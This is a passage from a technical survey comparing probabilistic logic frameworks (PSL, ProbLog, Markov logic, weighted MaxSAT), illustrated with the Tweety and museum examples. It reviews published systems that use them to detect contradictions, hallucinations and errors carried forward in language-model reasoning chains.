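- a or b = min(a + b, 1)

A rule "if a, then b" is fully satisfied when b is at least as large as a. Otherwise, its distance to satisfaction is a − b. PSL multiplies each distance, or its square, by the rule's weight and chooses the truth values that minimize the total. These are the most probable values under PSL's probability distribution. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't also a global one.

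For Tweety, let b be the truth value of "is a bird" and f that of "flies". With squared distances, PSL minimises

3(1 − b)² + max(b − f, 0)² + 2f².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 4b − f = 3 and b = 3f, so b = 9/11 (about 0.82) and f = 3/11 (about 0.27). None of the three rules is fully satisfied.

If the distances are not squared, the solution is b = 1 and f = 0, the same as the MaxSAT result. Bach and colleagues call this behaviour "winner take all" and show that it can be unhelpful when evidence conflicts. In their example, the evidence supports two mutually exclusive claims with strengths of 0.9 and 0.6, which could be an entailment model's scores for "the museum was open" and "the museum was closed". With unsquared distances, any split that gives the first claim between 0.4 and 0.9 is equally good, even one that favours the weaker claim. Squared distances give a single answer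 of 0.65 and 0.35.

The 0.27 for "flies" is a truth value in the single assignment that best balances the rules, not a probability like the 0.25 from Markov logic. If we remove the rule that penguins do not fly, PSL gives "flies" a value of 1, even though "birds fly" has a weight of only 1, because all the remaining rules can be fully satisfied. Weights affect the values PSL assigns only when rules conflict.

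Truth values also combine differently from probabilities. If ten claims each have a value of 0.9, PSL gives their conjunction a value of 0. If the claims were independent and each had a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten were true would be 0.35. The PSL value equals the lowest probability the conjunction could have, which makes it a very pessimistic score for a long chain. Bach and colleagues let the user interpret the values as degrees of belief, confidences or rankings. The values can also represent things that come in degrees, such as how similar two phrases are.

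The unsquared version of PSL can also approximate weighted MaxSAT. Rounding its truth values to true or false in a suitable way satisfies at least three quarters of the best achievable weight. In the Tweety example, the best achievable weight is 5, so the guaranteed weight is 3.75. But the world in which Tweety is a bird that flies satisfies a weight of 4, so the approximation could return the wrong conclusion and still meet its guarantee.

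### ProbLog

ProbLog attaches probabilities to facts and treats these facts as independent. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, describe how it works. To make a rule uncertain, one can add an uncertain fact as an extra condition. If we leave out "penguins do not fly" and give the other two rules probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the program is:

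```
penguin(tweety).
0.9::r1.
0.6::r2.
bird(X) :- penguin(X), r1.
flies(X) :- bird(X), r2.
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". The facts r1 and r2 can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. For each one, ProbLog works out what follows from the rules and treats everything else as false (the closed-world assumption). Tweety flies only if r1 and r2 are both true, which has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The probability that Tweety is a bird is 0.9.

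Larger programs have too many combinations to list. Fierens and colleagues therefore translate the program into a propositional formula. In this example, the formula is that Tweety is a bird if and only if r1 is true, and flies if and only if Tweety is a bird and r2 is true. The "only if" expresses the closed-world assumption. They give r1 a weight of 0.9 when it is true and 0.1 when it is false, do the same for r2 with 0.6 and 0.4, and multiply these weights to get the weight of each world. Weighted model counting then adds the weights of all worlds in which a claim is true. Specialised software can often do this without visiting every world.

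A ProbLog rule can't have a negated conclusion, so "penguins do not fly" needs a predicate of its own. We can call it *flightless*, give the rule a probability of 0.85, and define a conflict as any case in which Tweety both flies and is flightless:

```
0.85::r3.
flightless(X) :- penguin(X), r3.
conflict :- flies(X), flightless(X).
```

| What the rules support | Probability | Probability given no conflict |
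|---|---|---|
| Both "flies" and "flightless" | 0.459 | – |
| Only "flies" | 0.081 | 0.15 |
| Only "flightless" | 0.391 | 0.72 |
| Neither | 0.069 | 0.13 |

The 0.54 is the probability that the rules support the chain's conclusion, whether or not they also support the opposite. The 0.459 is the probability of a contradiction. If we assume that the rules don't contradict each other, the probability that Tweety flies falls to 0.081/0.541, or 0.15. This is the same as conditioning on any other evidence, although here it discards almost half of the original probability.

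The 0.54 leaves out everything that counts against the conclusion, so a checker that reported only that figure would make the conclusion look slightly more likely than not.

### Why the answers differ

| Method | Tweety is a bird | Tweety flies | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact logic | entailed | entailed | Nothing, because the negations are entailed too |
| Markov logic | 0.90 | 0.25 | Probability over all worlds |
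| Weighted MaxSAT | true | false | Truth in the least costly world |
| PSL, squared | 0.82 | 0.27 | Truth value in the best compromise |
| ProbLog, without "penguins do not fly" | 0.90 | 0.54 | Probability that the rules support the claim |
| ProbLog, given no conflict | 0.82 | 0.15 | Same, if the rules don't contradict each other |

Some of the difference could come from the inputs, since ProbLog used probabilities and the other methods used weights. To check this, we can put the ProbLog probabilities into Markov logic. If a rule holds with probability p and otherwise has no effect, a world that violates it keeps a fraction 1 − p of its weight, which is equivalent to giving the rule a Markov logic weight of −ln(1 − p). With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.85 for the three rules, the four worlds have weights of 0.15, 0.4, 0.015 and 0.1, in the order of the Markov logic table. The probability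 that Tweety flies is 0.165/0.665, which is again about 0.25.

The gap between 0.25 and 0.15 comes almost entirely from the closed-world assumption. When no active rule determines whether Tweety flies, ProbLog counts only the world in which Tweety doesn't, whereas Markov logic also counts the world in which Tweety does.

The difference is larger for a claim that no rule mentions, such as "Tweety has a sister". ProbLog gives it a probability of 0, and Markov logic gives it 0.5. In PSL, every value from 0 to 1 fits equally well, so the result depends on the solver, unless someone adds a weak rule that pulls unsupported claims towards 0. A probability of 0.5 in Markov logic can mean either that the evidence is balanced or that there isn't any, which matters for a checker that looks for gaps.

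The languages also differ on circular reasoning. Suppose two steps in a chain support each other and nothing else supports either. In Markov logic, the world in which both are true satisfies both rules and is as probable as the world in which both are false. In ProbLog, both are false. Fierens and colleagues illustrate this with two people who would each start smoking under the other's influence, but who don't smoke if neither has another reason to start.

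### Matching the language to the chain

ProbLog suits the part of a chain that derives new claims from earlier ones, because it requires every claim to be ultimately supported by something other than the chain's own conclusions. It can also define when one step depends on another through any number of intermediate steps, which a general first-order rule in Markov logic can't do. This helps trace errors carried forward from earlier steps.

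ProbLog's main weakness is that it treats uncertain facts as independent. Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a museum being in Paris, 0.5 to it being in Amsterdam, and 0 to it being anywhere else. If a program lists the two cities as separate facts, ProbLog gives "Paris or Amsterdam" a probability of 0.75 instead of 1. To correct this, the programmer has to state that exactly one of the two facts is true. The same problem arises when one misreading of the source affects several premises, because their errors are not independent.

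Markov logic is better for claims that restrict each other without any natural order. In a scheduling problem, for instance, claims about who is free at three o'clock and which room is available may conflict, but neither is derived from the other. Weighted MaxSAT is enough for choosing which of these claims to reject. PSL makes most sense when there are many graded scores and the claims only need to be ranked by how suspicious they are.

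*Markov Logic Networks for Natural Language Question Answering* (Khot, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2015) provides some early evidence of what can go wrong when the rules come from text. Khot and colleagues tried to answer multiple-choice questions from a New York fourth-grade science exam, using rules that a program had extracted from about 47,000 sentences. One rule was that growing thicker fur in winter helps some animals stay warm.

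The first version gave the rules to a Markov logic solver almost exactly as extracted. It scored 33.6% on 108 questions, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. One reason is that a rule applied only if the question matched all of its conditions. A question about a fox that grows thick fur "as the season changes" doesn't mention winter, so the rule about fur would not apply. Grounding was also a problem, because some programs with only about 35 rules produced more than a million ground formulas before they ran out of time. A second version replaced the variables with constants that stood for typical animals and events. It avoided most of the grounding but scored only 34.5%.

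The third version, which Khot and colleagues call Praline, relied more on matching words and less on matching the structure of the formulas. It also imposed two conditions: a claim is false unless the question states it or a rule proves it, and no claim can help prove itself. Praline scored 48.8% on the same questions. On 68 new questions, a variant that could combine two rules scored 52.7%. Its score fell to 29.4% without the first condition and 30.9% without the second.

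ProbLog has both conditions built in, and Khot and colleagues suggest it may suit chains of inference better. Markov logic can express these conditions, but the user has to add them.

A simple method that counts shared words scored around 55%, so none of the three versions justified its extra complexity. Khot and colleagues got these results with the extraction tools of the time and weights they set by hand. A current language model would easily match "thick fur" to "thicker fur" and would probably write better rules, but it wouldn't change how Markov logic handles unsupported claims and circular arguments.

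### Tolerating contradictions without probabilities

In a paraconsistent logic, the Tweety premises can support both "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly" without supporting every other claim. "Tweety is a bird" remains uncontested. A checker can report which claims conflict, but it can't determine which of them is more probable.

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) combines a logic of this kind with facts from a language model. For each basic claim, the system asks the model separately whether it can verify the claim and whether it can refute it. The model may be able to do only the first, only the second, both or neither. These four results resemble the four rows of the ProbLog table, but without probabilities. The system stores each result so that it stays the same throughout a proof.

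Allen and colleagues prove that their reasoning procedure remains sound and complete when a model supplies the facts, meaning that it derives everything that follows in this logic and nothing that doesn't. The proof does not show that the facts are correct.

They tested the two questions on 800 question-and-answer pairs with six models. A verdict counted only if the model could verify the answer but not refute it, or the reverse. This method raised the F1 score (here, a measure of accuracy that weights true and false answers equally) by about 6 points over asking whether the answer was true, but it gave a verdict on only a little over half of the pairs. Some of the gain probably comes from skipping difficult cases, because the simpler method had to judge every pair. A fairer comparison would let the simpler method skip its least certain cases too.

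The results also depend on the model. In one part of the test, GPT models labeled 59% of the answers as both verifiable and refutable, compared with about 20% for Claude models. Such a conflict may therefore depend more on how a model responds to the two questions than on the claim.

Allen and colleagues also built a small knowledge base about medication, with 28 rules and 200 facts. Some of the rules were deliberately wrong, such as one stating that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The rules led to 712 further statements, which GPT-4o checked. The system found 92 conflicts, including one for each of the 25 opioids classed as non-addictive under the rules. It could still use undisputed conclusions, such as that ibuprofen relieves pain.

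However, a conflict between a rule and the model's opinion doesn't show which one is wrong. In this case the wrong rules were known in advance.

### How little exists for reasoning chains

Hardly any published work applies Markov logic or PSL directly to a language model's reasoning chain. The closest systems are VeriCoT, which uses exact logic, and *LCoT-GV* (2026), which treats the steps of a long chain as points in a graph and uses an entailment model to find the links between them. A neural network trained on such graphs then judges the chain. The links carry logical information, but *LCoT-GV* doesn't use weighted formulas or possible worlds.

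ProbLog has come closer in *OrLog* (Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues, 2026), a system for search queries such as "Museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums". A language model splits the query into simple claims. For each candidate, it then estimates how plausible each claim is from the relative probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False" as the next token. ProbLog combines these estimates into a probability that the candidate satisfies the whole query.

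With Llama-3.3-70B and the better of two search engines, the top result was correct for 30.8% of queries using ProbLog, compared with 26.3% when the model judged the whole query by itself. In both cases, the model could read a description of each candidate. Without the descriptions, ProbLog did worse than the model alone, at 16.1% compared with 19.2%. Hoveyda and colleagues attribute this reversal to poorly calibrated estimates. ProbLog helped most with queries that contained "or", which the language models tended to treat as "and". It made little difference to queries that only joined conditions with "and". The steps of a reasoning chain mostly depend on several premises being true together, so ProbLog might help a checker less than these overall figures suggest.

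*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) used PSL to estimate classifiers' error rates without knowing the right answers. If one classifier labels a phrase as a city and another labels it as an animal, at least one of them is wrong. Combining many such conflicts gave estimates of accuracy to within a few percent on four datasets. The same approach could, in principle, estimate how often a translator or an entailment model makes mistakes across many chains. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Dickens, Pryor and colleagues, 2024) connected PSL to neural networks and tested the combination on tasks that included question answering.

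Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, use Markov logic to detect unusual images, such as a blue stop sign. They score each image by the total weight of the rules it satisfies and skip calculating Z because it takes a long time. This doesn't affect the ranking, because Z is the same for every image, but the score is no longer a probability. A chain checker could use this shortcut to compare worlds for the same chain, but not to compare two chains, because their different formulas give different values of Z.

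The lack of work on chains may be partly because first-order rules often aren't needed. The Tweety calculations all involve one object, so "birds fly" could be written as "if Tweety is a bird, then Tweety flies", and a program that attaches weights to propositional claims would give the same results. First-order rules save work when the same rule applies to many objects, but a chain that answers one question may mention only a few.

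## Scoring contradictions

A solver can show that a set of claims conflicts, but not how serious the conflict is. In the museum example, the three claims are that the museum closes on Mondays, as the notice states, that the 3rd is a Monday, and that the museum is open on the 3rd. Suppose these claims have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.7, respectively, and are independent before the conflict is taken into account.

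### Four scores for the same conflict

One possible score is the least total weight of claims that must be dropped to make the rest consistent, which weighted MaxSAT computes. If the weight of a claim is its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the notice has weight 2.20, the weekday 2.94 and the opening 0.85. Dropping the opening restores consistency and removes the least weight, so the score is 0.85.

The checker can also calculate the probability that the claims break a constraint. The only constraint here is that the three claims can't all be true. Without it, the probability that all three are true would be 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.60. The conflict probability of 0.459 in the ProbLog version of the Tweety example was this kind of score.

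If the checker rules that case out, it can recalculate the probability of each claim. The remaining worlds have a total probability of 0.40, and those in which the museum was open have a total probability of 0.10. The probability that the museum was open therefore falls from 0.7 to 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. The probability of the notice falls from 0.9 to 0.75, and that of the weekday from 0.95 to 0.88.

Finally, the checker can count the claims in the smallest conflicting set. Here that set has three, because any two of the claims are compatible. Many solvers can return a conflicting subset, but it may include claims that play no part in the conflict. To filter these out, the checker can remove each claim in turn and put it back only if the conflict disappears without it, although another set in the chain may still be smaller. Small sets deserve more trust because they depend on fewer translations.

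These scores change in different ways when a chain contains more than one contradiction. Suppose the chain also contains the statements that Ana was in Paris at noon and that she was in Rome at noon, each with a probability of 0.8.

| Score | Museum conflict alone | With the Paris and Rome claims |
|---|---|---|
| Least weight to drop | 0.85 | 2.23 |
| Probability that some constraint is broken | 0.60 | 0.86 |
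| Revised probability that the museum was open | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Size of the smallest conflicting set | 3 | 2 |

The least weight grows with each separate conflict, so it favours short chains unless the checker divides it by the number of claims. The probability of a broken constraint can't exceed 1, and in long chains with many conflicts it gets too close to 1 to separate bad chains from worse ones. The revised probability applies to a single claim and ignores unrelated conflicts, which makes it the most useful of the four for ranking steps. The size of the smallest set is a poor measure of how bad the chain is, but the set itself is the best explanation to show a reader.

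The choice of weights can change which claims a solver drops. Suppose a claim with a probability of 0.99 conflicts with each of two other claims, which have probabilities of 0.6. If the checker uses these probabilities as weights, the strong claim has a weight of 0.99 and the two weak ones have a total weight of 1.2, so the solver drops the strong one. With log odds as weights, the totals are 4.60 and 0.81, so the solver drops the weak ones. Log odds give the better answer here because the world where only the strong claim is true is 44 times as probable as the world where only the two weak ones are true.

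### How the method developed

The first systems of this kind checked sets of short answers, not reasoning chains. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked Macaw, a question-answering model, thousands of yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants. They gave the answers, weighted by the model's confidence, to a weighted MaxSAT solver. They also gave it 2,612 constraints, such as "a dog has a tail" and "nothing is both a bird and a fish", which they had selected from existing databases. The solver could reverse an answer or violate a constraint, but incurred a penalty for either.

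For instance, Macaw had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Giving up "plant" would have clashed with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver gave up "vertebrate". Overall, the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfied rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. The F1 score, which combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims that are accepted, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. It helped that Macaw accepted about 98% of the true claims but also many false ones, because constraints that exclude combinations are good at catching claims that were wrongly accepted.

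Writing constraints by hand is impractical for open-ended text. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) uses the output of an entailment model instead. Its system, ConCoRD, compares answers in pairs and estimates whether one entails or contradicts the other. In one example, the base model's top answer is Tbilisi both for the capital of Georgia and for the capital of Afghanistan. The entailment model detects a contradiction, and the solver changes the second answer to Kabul.

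On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 score of the same size of Macaw model from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. Replacing the estimated constraints with the hand-written ones gave higher consistency (0.934) but lower F1 (0.862), so a more consistent set of answers can be less accurate. Because ConCoRD compares only pairs, it could miss a three-way contradiction like the one about the museum.

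REFLEX, introduced in *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), handles rules with several premises. It has a model generate reasons for each possible answer to a question, then reasons for those reasons, along with the negation of each statement. It then asks the model whether each statement is true and each inference holds, and passes the results to a MaxSAT solver. Each question produced, on average, more than 350 nodes and 80 constraints. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, but overall accuracy did not change.

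All three systems minimize the total weight they drop to resolve contradictions, and their main output is the repaired set of answers. That minimum weight could serve as a score for a reasoning chain, although none of the three was built for that.

### Weighing a claim against conflicting passages

FactReasoner calculates revised probabilities instead. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, designed it to check long answers against sources such as Wikipedia. A language model splits an answer into short claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. A search engine finds passages, and a language model or a smaller entailment model judges whether each passage entails a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The judgment comes with a strength p, which determines how much weight each combination of truth values receives:

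| Passage | Claim | If the passage entails the claim | If the passage contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | p | 1 − p |
| true | false | 1 − p | p |
| false | true | p | p |
| false | false | p | p |

A claim starts with a probability of 0.5 and a passage from a reliable source with 0.99. Suppose the claim is that the museum was open on the 3rd. A listings page supports it with a strength of 0.8, and the museum's own page contradicts it with a strength of 0.9. (Marinescu and colleagues use the same strengths in their example.) To find the total weight for each truth value of the claim, one adds up the cases in which each page is true or false:

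- Claim true: 0.5 × (0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.8) × (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.108 = 0.0432
- Claim false: 0.5 × (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) × (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.5 × 0.206 × 0.9 = 0.0927

The probability that the museum was open is 0.0432/(0.0432 + 0.0927), or 0.32. It would be 0.80 with only the listings page and 0.11 with only the museum's page.

A third passage can weaken the second by contradicting it. In an example from Marinescu and colleagues, this raises the claim's probability from 0.32 to 0.59, enough for FactReasoner to count it as supported. The increase depends heavily on the strength of the new contradiction. With the same tables, a strength of 0.9 raises the probability only to 0.41, and reaching 0.59 requires a strength of about 0.985.

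Marinescu and colleagues tested FactReasoner on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, in which people had labelled each claim as supported or not. FactReasoner had an F1 score of 0.83 with Llama-3.1-70B as the language model and passages from Wikipedia. Three methods that only prompt a language model to judge whether the passages support a claim scored between 0.64 and 0.73.

Most of this advantage seems to come from using more passages. The simpler methods compared each claim only with the passages found for it, while FactReasoner compared it with the passages found for every claim in the biography. FactReasoner's score fell to 0.71 when it used the same passages as the simpler methods. Adding the relations between passages, which the third-passage example depends on, made no difference. With Google results instead of Wikipedia, the simpler methods scored 0.81 or 0.82 and FactReasoner again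 scored 0.83.

FactReasoner also has no factors that link one claim directly to another. If an answer includes both "the museum was open" and "the museum was closed", and no passage mentions either, both claims keep a probability of 0.5. Checking a reasoning chain would require adding these factors, using the same table for contradictions.

Marinescu and colleagues score a whole answer by averaging −P log P over its claims, where P is a claim's probability, and treat a result near 0 as a sign of a truthful answer. This works when the probabilities are near 1, but −P log P also approaches 0 as P does, so an answer made up entirely of refuted claims would also be scored as truthful. Averaging the probabilities themselves would avoid this.

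### A tree of related claims

When no sources are available, a checker can still compare a claim with other claims the model accepts. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2025) starts with one statement and has the model generate related ones. The model may split the statement into parts, write premises that support or contradict it, or write corrected versions of it. It repeats this for each new statement, to a depth of two. An entailment model then labels how each generated premise or correction relates to the statement it came from.

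The method uses labelled statements to convert the model's confidence into a probability. In a sample of these statements, the model gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 65% of the true ones and 32% of the false ones. If true and false statements are equally common, a statement with a confidence of 0.95 therefore has a probability of being true of only 0.65/(0.65 + 0.32), or 0.67.

Now suppose the model is just as confident in a statement that contradicts the original. If the original is true, the new statement must be false, and false statements receive this much confidence 32% of the time. If the original is false, the new statement could be true or false. Hou and colleagues give these equal probability, which makes the chance of this much confidence 48.5%. The contradiction multiplies the original's odds of being true by 0.32/0.485, or 0.66, which lowers its probability from 0.67 to 0.57.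 A second contradicting statement lowers it to 0.47. A supporting premise with the same confidence would exactly cancel one of the contradictions.

Hou and colleagues compared this method with SelfCheckGPT on GPT-3.5. SelfCheckGPT samples further answers from the model and checks whether they agree with the statement. They measured AUROC, the probability (here as a percentage) that a method rates a randomly chosen false statement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one.

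| Dataset | Model's confidence alone | SelfCheckGPT | Belief Tree Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (Wikibio-GPT3) | 73.1 | 82.6 | 80.7 |
| Science answers (FELM-Science) | 75.5 | 77.4 | 79.1 |
| Mixed topics (FactCheckGPT) | 76.0 | 74.9 | 79.4 |

The tree did best on two of the three datasets, but not every kind of related claim was useful by itself. On the science answers, a tree made only of corrected versions scored 77.4. One made only of supporting and contradicting premises scored 70.2, worse than the model's confidence without a tree. Perhaps the model judged the premises no better than the original statement, so the premises added more noise than information.

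### Dropping the formulas that don't fit

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, use conflicts to repair faulty translations. Their system, SSR, translates a whole problem into logic and uses the solver Z3 to answer it. It works as follows:

1. A language model translates the sentences of the problem into formulas and the question into a query.
2. A filter replaces each malformed formula with "true", which has no effect on the solver. If it has to replace more than one, or the query itself, SSR gives up on logic and the model answers with an ordinary reasoning chain.
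3. Each remaining formula gets a weight of exp(−H), where H is the average entropy of the tokens that the model wrote for it. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.
4. If the formulas conflict, the solver finds the subset with the largest total weight that can all be true together.
5. The solver tests each possible answer against this subset. If only one is possible, SSR returns it.
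6. If several are possible, SSR searches for a single missing fact that would settle the question, and asks the language model whether the problem or common knowledge supports it.

Suppose the translator renders the notice and the weekday correctly but turns "the museum did not open on the 3rd" into Open(third). If the two correct formulas have an entropy of 0.1 and the wrong one has 0.6, their weights are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.55. The heaviest subset without a conflict contains the two correct formulas and has a total weight of 1.81. Pairing the wrong formula with either correct one gives a total of 1.45.

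Suppose instead that the translator leaves out the weekday, and the query is whether the museum was open on the 3rd. Both answers are now possible. The solver finds that adding Monday(third) would rule out "yes". It then works backwards to find a fact that would entail this one, such as that the 2nd was a Sunday. When the solver can go back no further, the model has to confirm the last fact found. The model doesn't choose the answer directly, but it may still be too likely to confirm the fact it is shown.

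With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, SSR answered 86.0% of the ProofWriter puzzles correctly, compared with 58.1% for plain reasoning chains and 73.4% for VeriCoT. But SSR barely changed accuracy on FOLIO, whose sentences are longer and depend more on unstated common knowledge. It scored 64.6%, compared with 64.5% for plain chains and 66.0% for VeriCoT. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to fewer FOLIO problems reaching the solver.

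GPT-5.4 had less room to improve, but SSR still helped. The table also includes Logic-LM, an earlier method that translates the problem and uses an exact solver. LogicalDeduction consists of puzzles about ordering objects.

| Benchmark | Plain chains | VeriCoT | Logic-LM | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 98.5% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ProofWriter | 87.1% | 89.2% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| FOLIO | 74.5% | 72.3% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
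| LogicalDeduction | 76.6% | 79.9% | 88.7% | 90.0% |

Exact solving accounts for most of the gain over plain chains on three of these benchmarks and about half on FOLIO. SSR adds between 0 and 3.6 points to Logic-LM. The entropy weights hardly matter. When Wang and colleagues gave every formula the same weight, Qwen's accuracy fell by 1.5 points on ProofWriter, by half a point on FOLIO and not at all on the other two. Each benchmark had 200 problems, so 1.5 points is three problems. Removing the filter had a much larger effect, reducing Qwen's accuracy on FOLIO to 48.0%.

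SSR can discard conflicting formulas because it translates only the problem. The sentences of a well-made puzzle don't contradict each other, so a conflict almost always means that a translation is wrong. In a reasoning chain, a conflict may instead be the mistake that the checker is looking for. A chain checker that used this method would have to report the formulas it discarded. Preferably, it would also translate the sources and the chain separately, so that it could distinguish conflicts caused by translation errors from those caused by reasoning mistakes.

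### How weak conflicts add up

Suppose a chain has 20 constraints, each with a 5% chance of being broken. If they are independent, the probability that at least one is broken is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. A checker with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the chain without good evidence for any particular contradiction. A chain of only seven unrelated claims would also be flagged if an entailment model gave each of its 21 pairs a 5% chance of conflict.

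The calculation is correct if the estimates are accurate and independent, but they are often neither. If all 20 estimates reflect the same misreading of one sentence, the constraints may all fail together or not at all, in which case the probability that at least one fails is 0.05. If no two constraints can fail together, that probability is 1.

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they built *PL-Guard*, a safety filter for language models. A model estimates the probability of basic claims such as "the request is harmful", and ProbLog calculates the probability that the response violates each rule of a policy. A detailed policy offers more ways to violate it, so many small probabilities could add up to a high total even if no single violation was likely. PL-Guard therefore uses only the probability of the most likely violation. In the example with 20 constraints,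 this would give 0.05, the lowest the overall probability could be.

On 450 test prompts, PL-Guard reduced the share of harmful requests that the model helped with from 22.0% to 0.5%, but raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 2.0% to 14.4%. As the number of basic claims in the policy rose from 4 to 24, refusals of harmless requests fell from 16.4% to 14.4%. Chatterji and colleagues did not test the combined probability for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much the strongest-violation rule helped.

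Using only the strongest conflict as the score can underestimate the chance of a contradiction. Ten independent conflicts with a probability of 0.4 each would still score 0.4, although the probability that at least one is real is about 0.99. A reasonable compromise is to group conflicts that share a claim or a source, take the highest probability in each group, and combine these as if the groups were independent.

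Revised probabilities can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose one passage supports a claim with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a strength of 0.6. FactReasoner gives the claim a probability of 0.72. If nine more websites have copied the contradicting passage, the probability falls to 0.07, even though the copies add no evidence.

Comparing each claim with more passages helps only if the entailment model rarely reports contradictions that aren't there. When Marinescu and colleagues used a small entailment model on the biographies and compared each claim only with its own passages, FactReasoner labelled an average of 5 claims per biography as contradicted, and its F1 score was 0.66. Comparing each claim with every passage raised the number of contradicted claims to 16 and lowered the F1 score to 0.53. With Llama-3.1-70B as the entailment model, the same change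 raised the number only from 1 to 2 and improved the score.

ConCoRD also corrects a related problem. Suppose a belief entails ten other statements, each with a strength of 0.9, and the system accepts nine of them but rejects the tenth. Rejecting the belief satisfies all ten entailments, while keeping it violates one, so the entailments favour rejection by a factor of 10. Mitchell and colleagues changed the weights so that a belief gets credit for each entailed statement that is true. The entailments then favour keeping the belief by a factor of 10,000. This correction consistently improved results, but it counts every confirmation separately, so ten paraphrases of one fact would support a false belief as strongly as ten separate facts.

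### When the lightest claim is true

A solver that minimises the dropped weight drops the claim with the least support, whether or not it is false. Suppose the museum opened on Monday the 3rd for a public holiday. The model's claim that it was open is then true, and the notice is wrong for that day. The checker correctly detects a contradiction, but the solver still drops the model's claim because it has the lowest weight.

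In BeliefBank, several weak constraints could together overturn a correct answer. Macaw had answered correctly that a rat is not a cat. It had also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and weak constraints linked these traits to cats. Together they outweighed a strong opposing constraint, and the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat". This happened even though Kassner and colleagues had tuned the weights automatically.

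Such mistakes matter more when a system uses the scores to rewrite text. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses FactReasoner to find claims with a probability of 0.5 or less. A language model receives these claims, along with passages relevant to the ones judged false, and rewrites the answer. The method was tested on explanations from an online forum, half of them replaced by deliberately false ones. The share of supported claims rose by an average of 21 percentage points across four models. However, FactReasoner also measured this share, and asking a model to correct the answer from its own knowledge raised it by 17 points.

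People who reviewed 30 of the corrections found that FactCorrector had fixed 67.4% of the incorrect claims but had failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. In another test, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used 100 true claims, each with both supporting and conflicting passages, so FactCorrector should have changed nothing. A language model judged that 87% of the claims had kept their meaning when FactCorrector ran on Mixtral, 78% on Granite and 60% on Llama-3.3-70B.

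A chain checker can reduce this risk by showing the whole set of conflicting claims and the penalty for each repair, instead of just deleting a claim. In the museum example, the penalty is 0.85 for dropping the opening, 2.20 for the notice and 2.94 for the weekday. These penalties are log odds, so the difference between the first two means that the opening is about four times as likely as the notice to be the only false claim. That is a good reason to check the opening first, but not to delete it without checking the notice.

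## Scoring gaps and errors carried forward

The contradiction scores would all miss the step "Ana went there with her sister", because it conflicts with nothing. To find gaps, a checker also has to measure how well the premises support each step. For ordinary sentences, it can use an entailment model to estimate the probability that the premises entail the step. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sarah, who puts on her running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk at sunset. An entailment model might give "Sarah is going for an evening run" a score of 0.85. It should give "Sarah lives in Philadelphia" a low score, even though nothing shows that it is false.

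Deciding which premises to give the model is harder. Including everything earlier in the chain, the obvious choice, can hide errors carried forward from previous steps.

### How earlier steps hide an error

In the version of the museum example where the question doesn't give the weekday, the model writes that the 3rd was a Monday, that the museum was therefore closed, and that Ana didn't visit it. The second step follows from the first and the museum's notice, and the third follows from the second. A checker that compares each step with all the earlier text would flag only the first step. It would give the final answer a high score, even though that answer depends on the guessed weekday.

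Language models often miss such steps even when prompted to find them. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call them accumulation errors. They had models label each step of a chain as correct, wrong in itself or an accumulation error. GPT-4o identified only 13.2% of the accumulation errors in chains that had reached wrong answers to school maths problems, when given the question and the whole chain up to each step.

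Their alternative has three stages. A language model first lists the earlier steps that each step directly relies on. It then checks each step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against only the listed steps. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and labels a sound step as an accumulation error if anything it relies on is wrong. This raised the share of accumulation errors that GPT-4o recognised to 44.9%. The program can only trace errors that the model has already found, and GPT-4o found just 55% of the steps that were wrong in themselves.

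The narrower view also produces some false alarms. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 96.8% of the correct steps in these chains as correct when it was given everything, but 88.8% when it was given only the listed steps. The loss was much larger for the 8B version, whose accuracy on chains with right answers fell from 92% to 65%.

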